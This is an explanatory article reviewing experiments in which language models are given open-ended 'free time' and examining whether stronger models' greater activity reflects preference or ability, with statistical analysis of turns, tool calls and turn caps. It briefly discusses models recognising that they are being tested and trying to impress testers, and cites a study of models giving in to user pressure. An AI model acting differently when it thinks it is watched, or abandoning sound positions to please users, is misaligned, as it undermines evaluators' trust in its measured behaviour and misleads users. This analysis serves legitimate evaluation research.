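# Do more capable language models do more when left to choose their own activity, and is that preference or ability?

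## What does it mean for a language model to choose its own activity?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a further round of training that rewards responses people rate highly and solutions that pass automatic checks. In most of this training, and in most later use, someone gives the model a task. Since 2025, several researchers have instead given models a computer, a folder of files or just a blank page, told them to do whatever they like, and recorded what they do.

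Stronger models seem to do more when left to choose their own activity. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran twenty models under these conditions. Models with higher scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, tended to take more steps, call more tools and cover more topics. This could be because the preference for activity grows with capability, or because more capable models are better at using a computer. Telling these explanations apart requires being clear about what such an experiment records and what "choose" means. The experiments support only a thin sense of the word, in which a model chooses when the prompt leaves several things open and the model's output settles which of them happens. Choosing in this sense doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

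### How a session runs

A model by itself can only emit text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that prompts it, carries out its requests and determines when the prompting stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to run a program, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an output without a tool call.

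Each pass through the loop is a turn. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a small example in the documentation of its agent software, for the request to fix some failing tests. On turn one the model's output calls for the tests to run, and three fail. On turn two it reads the two relevant files. On turn three it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. Turn four is a sentence of text reporting the fix, with no tool call, and the session ends there. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final reply, so the same session would count as one turn in Codex.)

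The model carries nothing from one turn to the next except this growing text. When it has a task, the user's request stays at the top of the text and guides what follows. When it has no task, almost everything it reads after the first turn is its own earlier output and the results of its own tool calls. An arbitrary first step, such as a search for astronomy news, can therefore determine the direction of the whole session.

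### How a session ends

A session can end in three ways. The model can end it by replying without a tool call or by calling a special "done" tool, the harness can end it at a turn cap set by the experimenter, or the run can fail. Anthropic's software labels these outcomes separately as a success, an error for reaching the maximum number of turns, and an error during execution.

The boundary between the first two depends on the harness. In Anthropic's loop, a reply without a tool call ends the session. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, according to its *ReAct Agent* documentation, a model finishes only by calling a "submit" tool. If it merely stops calling tools, it receives a message telling it to proceed to the next step or submit. Models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it, which the institute treats as an oversight to correct. In Szeider's (2025)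 *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the model could not end the session, because the harness started it again after every completed response, for exactly ten cycles. So a paragraph of text with no tool call ends the session in Anthropic's harness, triggers a message to continue in UK AISI's, and has no effect on the session's length in Szeider's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes testing an agent as testing "the harness and the model working together", and a turn count likewise depends on both.

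A turn cap also hides how long some sessions would have lasted. If a session stops at a cap of ten turns, the model would have continued for at least one more turn, and perhaps for a hundred. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Wang and colleagues set their cap at ten and logged whether each session ended through the done tool or at the limit, which at least identifies the sessions whose true length is unknown.

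A session can break down in several ways, some of them easy to miss. The software may crash. The accumulated text may outgrow the context window, the most the model can read at once, in which case the institute's agent stops by default. Or the session may continue even though the harness cannot interpret the model's outputs. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) reports this last problem with Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. The study ran ten models in two environments, a nearly empty folder and a set of detailed public-service records. When left free, Gemma produced no document and no task of its own in either environment, and only the logs show that the two zeros have different causes. In the nearly empty folder, the harness could not read 54.7% of Gemma's turns, so the zero there may reflect a failure to work the interface. Among the records, Gemma still produced nothing,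 although its outputs were almost always well formed.

### The free-time setting

In a free-time setting, an experiment gives a model no task and tells it to do or write what it likes. The designs differ a good deal. Wang and colleagues placed each model in a fresh, empty virtual computer with a command line, web search, a tool for fetching web pages and a done tool. The prompt began "You have some free time. Do whatever you'd like", and added that the model could signal when it was done. They also ran a version without tools, where the model wrote about anything it wanted. Kozachek and Srivastava used three open prompts, the barest of which was "Do what you want.", and gave the model a finish action and a limit of fifty turns.

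None of these prompts is neutral, and it is hard to see how one could be. "Do what you want" is grammatically an order. Post-training has rewarded the model for giving users what they seem to be asking for, and a user who offers a computer and some free time seems to be asking to see something. A model that responds by drawing a fractal may be acting on a preference for fractals, but it may equally be drawing one because training has taught it to treat such prompts as requests for something to look at. Stopping at once would also be a legitimate response, but it looks like a poor answer to a request, so training on requests does little to encourage it.

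Other designs direct the model more. Szeider's prompt told the model it had no external task, but also described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and added that "you must proactively choose what to explore". Activity under that prompt is close to following an instruction. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a harness that told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to generate a task for itself before each run. They acknowledge that "there is no absolute open-endedness". Their agent did not look around its folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. It set itself standard programming-course exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and several checkers for square numbers, which the researchers attribute to how common those exercises are in training data. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes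 a much less directed agent, which receives no prompt to generate tasks, create, experiment or play. The paper still calls the agent's activity "minimally directed", and a study can hardly claim more than that.

Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their prompts for two of their models and ran each version ten times per environment. The wording affected how much the models did more than the kind of thing they did. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote empty filler files, and Qwen2.5-7B still read a great deal and wrote little. But in one environment, the share of Llama's runs that produced something rose from 53% under "Do what you want." to between 80% and 100% under two paraphrases. In another, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, in none under one paraphrase and in all under the other. Ten runs is a small number, but a swing from none to all is too large to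 put down to chance. This is a problem for studies that measure how much a model does, because the result depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

The same study suggests that many models do not treat an open prompt as free time. Of the open-ended runs among the public-service records, 32.4% contained a statement that the model needed an instruction. The harness provided no way to ask anyone a question, so a run that might have ended in a request for clarification was recorded as inaction. The researchers later tried a vague work instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The nine models they could compare behaved almost exactly as they had under the open prompts, producing something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% before.

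### Ability, preference and persistence

Suppose two models each stop after four turns, so they look identical on a chart of turns per session. Model A tries to plot a fractal, but three attempts to install a plotting library fail, and it calls the done tool on turn four. Model B writes a short script that draws the fractal in text characters, runs it, and enlarges the picture. It calls the done tool on turn four because it has made the picture it set out to make.

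A stopped because it lacked ability, meaning what a model can do if it tries, including using its tools and recovering from errors. If the library had worked, A might have continued for thirty turns. B could have continued but stopped anyway. Its choice of a fractal may show a preference, meaning a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, but a single session cannot establish that. B would have to draw fractals again on other occasions, with other things equally open to it. Persistence is continuing to act when nothing requires it and stopping is allowed. It describes behaviour, and ability and preference are two of the things that might explain it. Szeider's models could not stop, so they cannot show persistence in this sense, however much they wrote.

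Long sessions are also hard to interpret. Kozachek and Srivastava gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral-Small-2603 the same free prompt and the same files. Claude read each file once, stated that its understanding was complete, and finished on turn nine. Mistral repeated the same actions until it reached the fifty-turn cap, when it was rereading the introductory file it had opened on turn one. Mistral was more than five times as active by turn count, but few people would say this showed a stronger interest in the files.

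Economists who study consumers distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person, or a model, says it would choose when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is shown by choices that the chooser must then carry out. Wang and colleagues used revealed preferences for most of their study. They offered a model two tasks and had it write its choice on the first line, then begin the chosen task immediately, so a model that picked the longer of two sorting jobs had to sort the longer list. It is unclear whether extra work is a burden to a model, as it would be to a person. But the design does make the model act on its choice, and other researchers have found a substantial difference between what language models say they would do and what they do.

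A free-time session also reveals a model's choices, but we don't know which alternatives the model had. Inferring a preference from a choice assumes that the rejected options were available, and an option that a model cannot carry out was never available to it. A model that abandons programming after three failed commands and reads the news instead may have switched because it couldn't get the program to work, not because it prefers the news. Ability therefore affects the measurement of preference, and weak models' preferences are the hardest to infer.

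### Reading the correlations

Claims that stronger models do more rest on correlations across a set of models, each with a capability score $x$ and an amount of activity $y$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of $x$ and $y$. The value of $r$ runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square is the share of the variation in activity that a straight line fitted to the points accounts for, so when $r$ is 0.5, the line accounts for a quarter of the variation.

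Spearman's $\rho$ (rho) is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw values, so it measures whether the order agrees and ignores the size of the gaps. If five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 turns, $\rho$ is 1 because the order agrees perfectly, while $r$ is 0.91 because the last model takes more turns than the straight line through the other four would predict. Wang and colleagues report both figures and put more weight on Pearson's $r$, arguing that the size of the differences matters. However, one or two extreme models can pull $r$ up or down, so it helps to check that the two figures roughly agree. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked their ten models by how often they produced something, once in the nearly empty folder and once among the records. The two rankings correlated at a $\rho$ of 0.79, which means the order mostly carried over. For how often the models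 read the files, $\rho$ was 0.19, which is a very weak relation.

The p-value that accompanies a correlation is the probability of getting one at least this far from zero if the two quantities were in fact unrelated. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real relation. The p-value depends heavily on the number of models, so $r$ has to reach about 0.44 to meet that threshold with twenty models and about 0.67 with nine. A small p-value makes luck a poor explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right.

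A more capable model might take more turns in a free session for several reasons. A model with a higher capability score is usually newer, and its developer has probably trained it longer on multi-step work with tools. Its commands fail less often, and it may more readily interpret "free time" as an invitation to make something impressive. It may also be worse at recognising that it has finished, or have stronger preferences for some activities. Each of these would add turns, and all of them can occur in the same session. The turn count reflects only their combined effect, so even a strong correlation between capability and turns cannot show which of them produced it. To find out, an experimenter has to change one while holding the others constant.

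## What did twenty models do when given free time?

In the free-time part of their August 2026 study, Wang and colleagues had twenty models from ten developers each write twenty essays on any subject and spend twenty sessions at an empty computer. The stronger models tended to write longer essays, take more turns and call more tools. At the computer, they more often drew mathematical pictures, while weaker models more often browsed the web.

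### The models and their scores

The weakest model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored 12 on the Intelligence Index. The two strongest, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57. Nine of the twenty always reasoned, writing out a chain of thought before answering or acting. Nine never did, and two had an adaptive setting that varied how much they reasoned.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Reasoning |
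|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 12 | never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 14 | never |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 16 | never |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 19 | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 21 | never |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 23 | never |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 24 | always |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 24 | always |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 27 | always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 37 | never |
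| Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen | 37 | always |
| o3 | OpenAI | 38 | always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 44 | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 46 | never |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 47 | adaptive |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 47 | always |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 50 | always |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53 | always |
| GPT 5.4 | OpenAI | 57 | adaptive |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57 | always |

Nine models score between 12 and 27, and the other eleven score between 37 and 57. A correlation across all twenty can therefore come largely from the difference between these two groups, even if activity doesn't rise steadily with score within either group. The stronger group also contains more of the reasoning models, which the study allowed longer outputs.

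The index partly measures skill with tools. Version 4.0, as VentureBeat reported at its launch, combines ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general knowledge. In one of the tests, GDPval-AA, a model uses a command line and web browsing to produce the documents, slides and spreadsheets that professionals make. The models had almost the same tools in their free time. A model that struggles with a command line will lose points on the index and will probably also have short, unproductive free sessions, so we should expect some correlation between index scores and free-time activity whatever the models prefer.

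The scores in the study appear to be on the version 4.0 scale and can't be compared directly with later scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in June to give more weight to agentic work. On the revised index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The strongest models in the study were already well behind the best available when the study appeared, and the gap has since grown.

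### How the essays and sessions worked

The essay prompt began "Write about anything you want" and left topic, format and style to the model. The session prompt began with the offer of free time described earlier, then allowed any topic, style or length and mentioned the terminal, the web and the option to signal when done. It did not mention the ten-turn limit.

The paper describes both prompts as offers of free time, and one appendix calls them the same prompt, but the essay prompt as printed doesn't offer free time. It instructs the model to write, so a model that obeys has to produce a text. With free time and a done tool, a model can reasonably do nothing. When a model behaves differently in the two settings, the cause could therefore be the tools or the wording.

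Every model ran at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word). At that setting the same prompt can lead to quite different sessions, so twenty repetitions give some idea of what a model usually does.

The researchers took the number of turns, the number of commands, the share of commands that failed and how each session ended directly from the logs. They used language models to label the content. Llama 3.3 70B read the essays and described the theme and tone of each in its own words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the session transcripts, which the researchers considered more complex, and noted what the model tried to do, what resulted, which topics it touched and whether the tools confused it. Further passes merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. Both labelling models were also among the twenty tested. The turn counts are therefore about as reliable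 as such data can be, but the findings on tone and topic depend on one model's judgement of another's output.

### How much the models did

The correlations with the Intelligence Index use one data point per model, averaged over its twenty sessions, so the 400 sessions yield twenty data points.

| Measure | Pearson's $r$ | p-value | Spearman's $\rho$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 0.66 | below 0.01 | 0.61 | below 0.01 |
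| Tool calls per session | 0.65 | below 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Distinct topics per session | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Words per free essay | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Words per answer to a question | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

A linear fit accounts for about 44% of the variation in turn counts between models ($0.66^2$), which is a lot for behaviour that no one asked for. But the three correlations from the sessions overlap a good deal, so they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. Models in this setting act by calling tools, so a session with more turns will nearly always have more tool calls. It also has more room to change the subject, so the rise in topics may be a by-product of the rise in turns.

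The essay result is weaker and just misses the usual threshold for significance. The last row shows a comparison from another part of the study, in which each model saw 900 pairs of questions, most of them from Quora, and answered the one it preferred from each pair. The average length of those answers hardly changed with capability. If stronger models were simply wordier, their answers should have been longer too, so Wang and colleagues infer that the extra length is specific to free writing.

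That inference is less secure than it looks from the two Pearson figures. The rank correlations are nearly the same, at 0.38 for essays and 0.34 for answers. The contrast between the Pearson figures therefore depends on the size of the gaps between models, and a few models with unusually long essays or answers could produce it.

The sessions have no such control. Testing whether stronger models take more turns specifically when they are free would require giving the same models an assigned task on the same computer and counting those turns too. The study did include assigned work from a set of professional tasks called GDPval, but the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to save money, so it can't provide that comparison. The correlation between capability and turns, the strongest of the free-time correlations, could therefore mean that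 stronger models take more turns whenever they have a computer, with or without a task.

### What they wrote and made

The essays were strikingly alike in mood. Llama 3.3 70B described 336 of the 400 as "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical", with 19 essays, and "lyrical", with 17. Memory was the most frequent subject and attention the second, and silence, stillness, imperfection and the ordinary were also popular. Few of the essays set out to inform or instruct, although that is most of what these models do for their users. (There were exceptions, such as an essay that introduced fungi as an overlooked kingdom of life.)

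The models agreed less on subject matter than on tone. Even after the researchers merged similar themes, 38 essays, fewer than one in ten, were about memory, and 28 were about attention. The models also differed in how often they chose an essay, a story or a poem. And "contemplative" is a broad word that a labelling model could apply to almost any reflective prose. Still, a figure as high as 84% must reflect some real similarity.

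The models differed more when they had a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to write programs that drew mathematical objects. They often chose the Mandelbrot set, a fractal made by repeatedly applying one formula to each point of the picture, or the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. It has the same Intelligence Index score as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so capability alone evidently does not determine what a model does with its time.

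The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 sort the sessions into four main categories: mathematical visualisation, creative writing, research on a particular subject, and web browsing with no evident purpose. Visualisation was more common among the stronger models and browsing among the weaker ones. Sessions that fitted none of the four went into a fifth category, and most of these contained substantial errors because the model was struggling with its tools. This category therefore reflects ability more than preference. Some of the browsing may too, since searching the web takes only one tool call, whereas drawing a fractal requires writing a working program.

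The fractals may be a sign of taste, but they are also standard demonstrations in programming courses and tutorials. When their small model set itself the task of writing calculators and password generators, Nachkov and colleagues attributed this to how common such exercises are in training data. A stronger model might be picking a more impressive exercise from the same stock.

### How the sessions ended

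Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often became confused by the tools and quit early. Stronger models more often used all ten turns instead of calling the done tool.

Two different things thus affect the correlation between capability and turns. The least capable models had short sessions at least partly because they could not work the computer, while the cap cut short many sessions of the most capable models. For example, a model that calls the done tool on turn six in half of its sessions and reaches the ten-turn cap in the other half has a recorded average of eight turns. If the capped sessions would otherwise have run to thirty turns, its true average is eighteen.

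The cap also understates the differences among the strongest models. Two models that nearly always reach it will look the same, even if one would otherwise have stopped at turn twelve and the other at turn two hundred. For the same reason, rerunning the experiment on today's far stronger models could not show much further increase in turns unless the cap were raised.

Every model that reached the ten-turn limit gets the same count, whatever it did with those turns. Because the prompt did not mention the limit, a model may have been halfway through a project it had planned to finish. Or it may have finished on turn five and then kept adding colours to the same fractal, or repeated itself, as Mistral did when it reread its files in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment.

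### What the researchers conclude

Wang and colleagues interpret the extra activity alongside a result from their forced-choice experiments, in which stronger models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a tedious job. They conclude that capable models avoid some tasks and "actively seek out and invest greater effort into other tasks". Together, the results count against the explanation that models simply produce more of everything as they grow more capable, because that would not explain the preference for shorter tedious jobs.

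The phrase "invest greater effort" is harder to support with these data. Turns are an imperfect measure of effort, because failed commands use them up too, and an efficient model can do in one script what a clumsy one does in five. "Seek out" has better support, from the content of the sessions rather than their length. A model that returns to cellular automata in session after session, when it could do many other things, shows at least some regular disposition. However, all twenty of its sessions began with the same prompt, and Kozachek and Srivastava found that changing the wording could take some behaviours from never occurring to always occurring, so the model's consistency under that prompt may not extend to others.

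The researchers also suggest that many of the preferences in their study are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. They acknowledge that they couldn't test this directly because they had no access to base models, the text predictors that exist before post-training. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant would help show which habits post-training added. The suggestion is somewhat plausible for the essays, since developers have little commercial reason to train a model to write meditations on silence. It is less convincing for the mathematical pictures, because drawing a Mandelbrot set is a small coding job, and the researchers themselves find it unsurprising that models with extensive training in coding prefer coding jobs.

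They also list the short sessions as a limitation, and note that more turns or a wider choice of tools could lead models to choose differently. Another concern is that recent models often recognise when someone is testing them. The researchers consider this a smaller problem for their study than for most, because the models had to carry out the tasks they chose and most of the choices had no obviously right answer. This reasoning applies better to the forced choices than to the free time. An empty computer and an invitation to do anything look very much like a test, and a model that suspects one might reasonably try to impress the testers. That would make its sessions longer and its pictures more elaborate, and stronger models would be better at both noticing the test and producing impressive work.

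## How strong is the link between capability and activity?

Among the twenty models that Wang and colleagues tested, scores on the Intelligence Index correlate with turns per session at 0.66 and with essay length at 0.43. Another twenty models would have given somewhat different figures. The finding that stronger models take more turns and call more tools holds up fairly well under the usual statistical checks, but the finding that they write longer essays mostly does not. The models that do more are also the newer ones, and these data can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of being newer.

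### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true values, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the error around a high $r$ is lopsided, and adding and subtracting a fixed margin gives a misleading range. The Fisher transformation gets around this by stretching the scale:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

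On the new scale, the errors roughly follow a bell curve with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of models. For twenty models, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or 0.243, so a margin of 1.96 standard errors is 0.475.

For tool calls, $r = 0.65$ becomes $z = 0.775$, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.25, which converts back to a correlation range of 0.29 to 0.85. The same steps give ranges of −0.02 to 0.73 for essay length ($r = 0.43$, $z = 0.460$), 0.31 to 0.85 for turns, and 0.16 to 0.80 for topics.

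These ranges are so wide that capability could account for anywhere from 8% to 72% of the variation in tool calls between models. The study therefore gives good evidence of the direction of the relation but little evidence of its size. For essays, even the direction is uncertain. The contrast with answers to questions is even less certain, because the interval for answer length (−0.38 to 0.50) overlaps most of the interval for essays.

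The paper also reports fifteen correlations with capability, and testing fifteen unrelated pairs has a good chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 here. The correlations for turns and tool calls still pass, with p-values of roughly 0.0015 and 0.002, but the correlation for topics does not, with a p-value of 0.01.

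The twenty models aren't independent, though all of this assumes they are. Models from the same company share training data, methods and much of their post-training, and eleven of the twenty come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As a rough lower limit, the twenty might carry only as much information as ten independent models, one for each developer. In that case, the interval for tool calls widens to 0.03 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

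One way to check whether differences between companies explain a correlation is to recalculate it with each company's models left out in turn. Wang and colleagues did this for their finding that stronger models more often avoid tedious work, and the correlation was weakest, at 0.49, without Google's Gemini models. They report no such check for the free-time measures. Another way is to compare each model only with others from the same company. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, did this for sixty models and a different behaviour, abandoning a sound position when a user keeps pushing. More capable models gave in less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Measured against each company's own average, the correlation was still −0.58, so differences between companies could not explain much of it. Wang and colleagues' data would allow only a crude version of this test, since they include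 no more than four models from any company.

### Other measures of capability

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeat the analysis with six other measures in place of the Intelligence Index. The first two are LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes for the better of two models' replies, with and without an adjustment for style, such as length and formatting. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the Coding Index is from Artificial Analysis, which also produces the Intelligence Index. The sixth measure is release date. The table gives Pearson's $r$ for each measure.

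| Measure | Models | Essay length | Answer length | Tool calls | Turns | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 20 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| LMArena | 20 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| LMArena, adjusted for style | 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
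| Coding Index | 20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Release date | 20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The figures for activity at the computer hardly move. Turns stay between 0.62 and 0.69, and tool calls between 0.56 and 0.65. This eases the concern that the Intelligence Index partly measures skill with tools, since the science questions in GPQA Diamond predict turns just as well. (A model that is good at science questions is usually good with a command line too, so this does not rule out ability as the explanation.)

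The link between capability and essay length depends more on the choice of capability measure. It is weaker on every other measure than on the Intelligence Index, and almost absent on the two LMArena ratings. The contrast with answer length also depends on that choice. It is large on the two indices from Artificial Analysis, almost absent on GPQA Diamond and reversed on the unadjusted LMArena rating, where answer length grows with capability more than essay length does. There is therefore little support for the claim that stronger models' tendency to write more is specific to when they are free.

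The seven rows all use the same sessions, so they are not seven replications. If these twenty models happened to be an unusual set, every row would share the error. The measures also agree closely. Across the models, the Intelligence Index has a rank correlation of 0.97 with both GPQA Diamond and the Coding Index.

A correlation of this size also appears when models are assigned a task. In *DSArena* (2026), people compared AI agents' analyses of assigned data-science problems, and the agents' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.676 with their number of tool calls. The equivalent figures in the free-time sessions run from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the measure of capability. The comparison is loose because the *DSArena* ratings come from votes on the analyses produced with those tool calls, so making more calls may itself have raised an agent's rating. Still, it gives no reason to think the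 correlation is stronger in free time.

### Newer or more capable?

Release date predicts activity about as well as capability does. The correlation with turns is 0.65 for release date and 0.66 for the Intelligence Index, and the correlation with topic entropy is 0.66 for release date and 0.56 for the Index. Release date is a proxy for everything that has changed in newer models, including their training.

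Newer and more capable models are largely the same models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A partial correlation is the standard tool for separating two such predictors. It estimates how closely capability and activity go together among models of the same age:

$$\rho_{ca \cdot d} = \frac{\rho_{ca} - \rho_{cd}\,\rho_{ad}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{cd}^2)(1-\rho_{ad}^2)}}$$

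Here $c$ is capability, $a$ is activity and $d$ is release date. For turns, Wang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.61 with capability and 0.60 with release date. They don't give the correlation between capability and release date, but they report that the Intelligence Index has correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 with the six other measures. If we assume the correlation between capability and release date is 0.85, the numerator is 0.61 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.10, the denominator is 0.42, and the partial correlation is 0.24.

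The assumption makes little difference. At 0.75 the partial correlation would be 0.30, and at 0.97 it would be 0.14. With twenty models, it would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant. Holding capability constant instead gives a partial correlation for date of between 0.04 and 0.27. The correlation for capability is slightly higher, but the difference is far too small to mean anything. These low correlations don't show that capability is irrelevant, because when two predictors move together this closely, holding one constant leaves hardly any variation in the other.

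Adding more models would be an inefficient way to separate the effect of capability from that of release date. Capability score and release date had a rank correlation of 0.92 across the 54 models for which Parikh had both. The correlation between capability and giving in to pressure shrank to −0.23 with date held constant, and the correlation between date and giving in shrank to −0.10 with capability held constant. Neither was significant, and Parikh concludes that the panel cannot separate the two. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.24 reliably would take well over a hundred models. Choosing models whose capability isn't closely tied to their age, such as a large and a small model that one company released on the same day, would be more efficient.

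### What the turn cap hides

A simple model shows how much the ten-turn cap could conceal. Suppose that after each turn a model continues with probability $q$, whatever it has done so far. The chance that the session reaches turn $k$ is $q^{k-1}$, and the average number of turns is the sum of these chances. Without a cap the sum is $1/(1-q)$. With a cap of ten, only the first ten terms count:

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^9 = \frac{1-q^{10}}{1-q}$$

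| Chance of continuing after each turn | Average turns, no cap | Average turns, cap of ten | Sessions cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 99% |

Under the cap, a model that would otherwise average 100 turns looks only about one and a half times as active as one that would average 10. Models that would otherwise average 100 and 1,000 turns differ by only about 0.4 turns, which is no more than the random error expected with twenty sessions per model.

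The ten-turn cap hides differences between models that would have continued past it, which would tend to weaken the correlation between capability and turns taken. But the cap also prevents one model with very long sessions from dominating the correlation. The figure of 0.66 applies to sessions of at most ten turns, and it could be quite different without the cap.

The logs allow a partial correction because they record which sessions the model ended itself. Under the same simple model, the chance of stopping on any turn is roughly the number of voluntary stops divided by the total number of turns. If a language model reaches the ten-turn cap in eighteen of its twenty sessions and stops on turn five in the other two, it has taken 190 turns and stopped twice. It therefore stops about once every 95 turns, although its recorded average is 9.5 turns per session. An estimate based on two stops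 is very rough, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 780 turns.

In real sessions, the probability of stopping won't be constant. A model that has just finished its fractal is presumably more likely to stop than one halfway through writing the program, and a model stuck in a loop may never stop. The first ten turns provide little evidence about either case.

### Why more turns bring more topics

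The measure that Wang and colleagues describe as the number of distinct topics appears in their appendix as "topic entropy". Entropy, in its usual sense, takes account of how evenly a session is spread over its topics as well as how many there are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the session spent on topic $i$. A session on one topic has an entropy of 0, and a session split equally among four topics has an entropy of 2. If one of the four takes up 70% of the session and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36, the same as for about two and a half equal topics.

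Longer sessions can have higher topic entropy. If each turn concerns a single topic, entropy cannot exceed 1 bit in a session of two turns but can reach 3.3 bits in a session of ten. Longer sessions would also cover more topics on average even if all models were equally likely to change topic. For example, if every model starts a new topic on one in five turns after the first, a session of three turns will cover 1.4 topics on average and a session of ten turns will cover 2.8.

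The correlation between capability and topics is therefore what we would expect from the correlation between capability and turns. Counting the topics in only the first three turns of each session, or comparing sessions of equal length, could show whether stronger models also cover more topics in the same number of turns. Wang and colleagues have released their code and the models' recorded responses, so others could run these checks without repeating the experiment.

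### Newer models and replications

Whether activity keeps rising, levels off or falls above an index score of 57 is unknown, because the two strongest models in the study scored 57. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 on 9 June, a week before it revised the index. The study also predates or leaves out GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models.

The index has changed several more times since June, so adding these models to the existing chart would take more than running new sessions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version dates from November, and at least 45% of its score comes from tests in which a model works in a terminal, operates business software or produces documents from a folder of files. One of these tests allows up to 500 turns per task. A replication that used the current index would compare the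 number of turns with a score that partly depends on sustaining long runs, so it would benefit from also including a measure such as GPQA Diamond.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the free-time result. Two later studies are related but have different designs. *Is this machine playing?* observed newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but every run lasted thirty hours, so the models did not choose how long to continue. Kozachek and Srivastava recorded 93,594 turns, 84.1% of which were spent exploring the environment.

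## Do other experiments show the same pattern?

Without a replication of Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions, the best available check is whether stronger models also do more in experiments with other designs. The results are mixed. On a simulated island, the strongest of three Claude models did far more than the weakest. Among ten models working in folders of public-service records, one of the smallest was the most productive. In an experiment where models could only write, keep notes and send messages, the ranking depends on whether one counts text or tool calls. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies count as activity.

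### Thirty hours on an island

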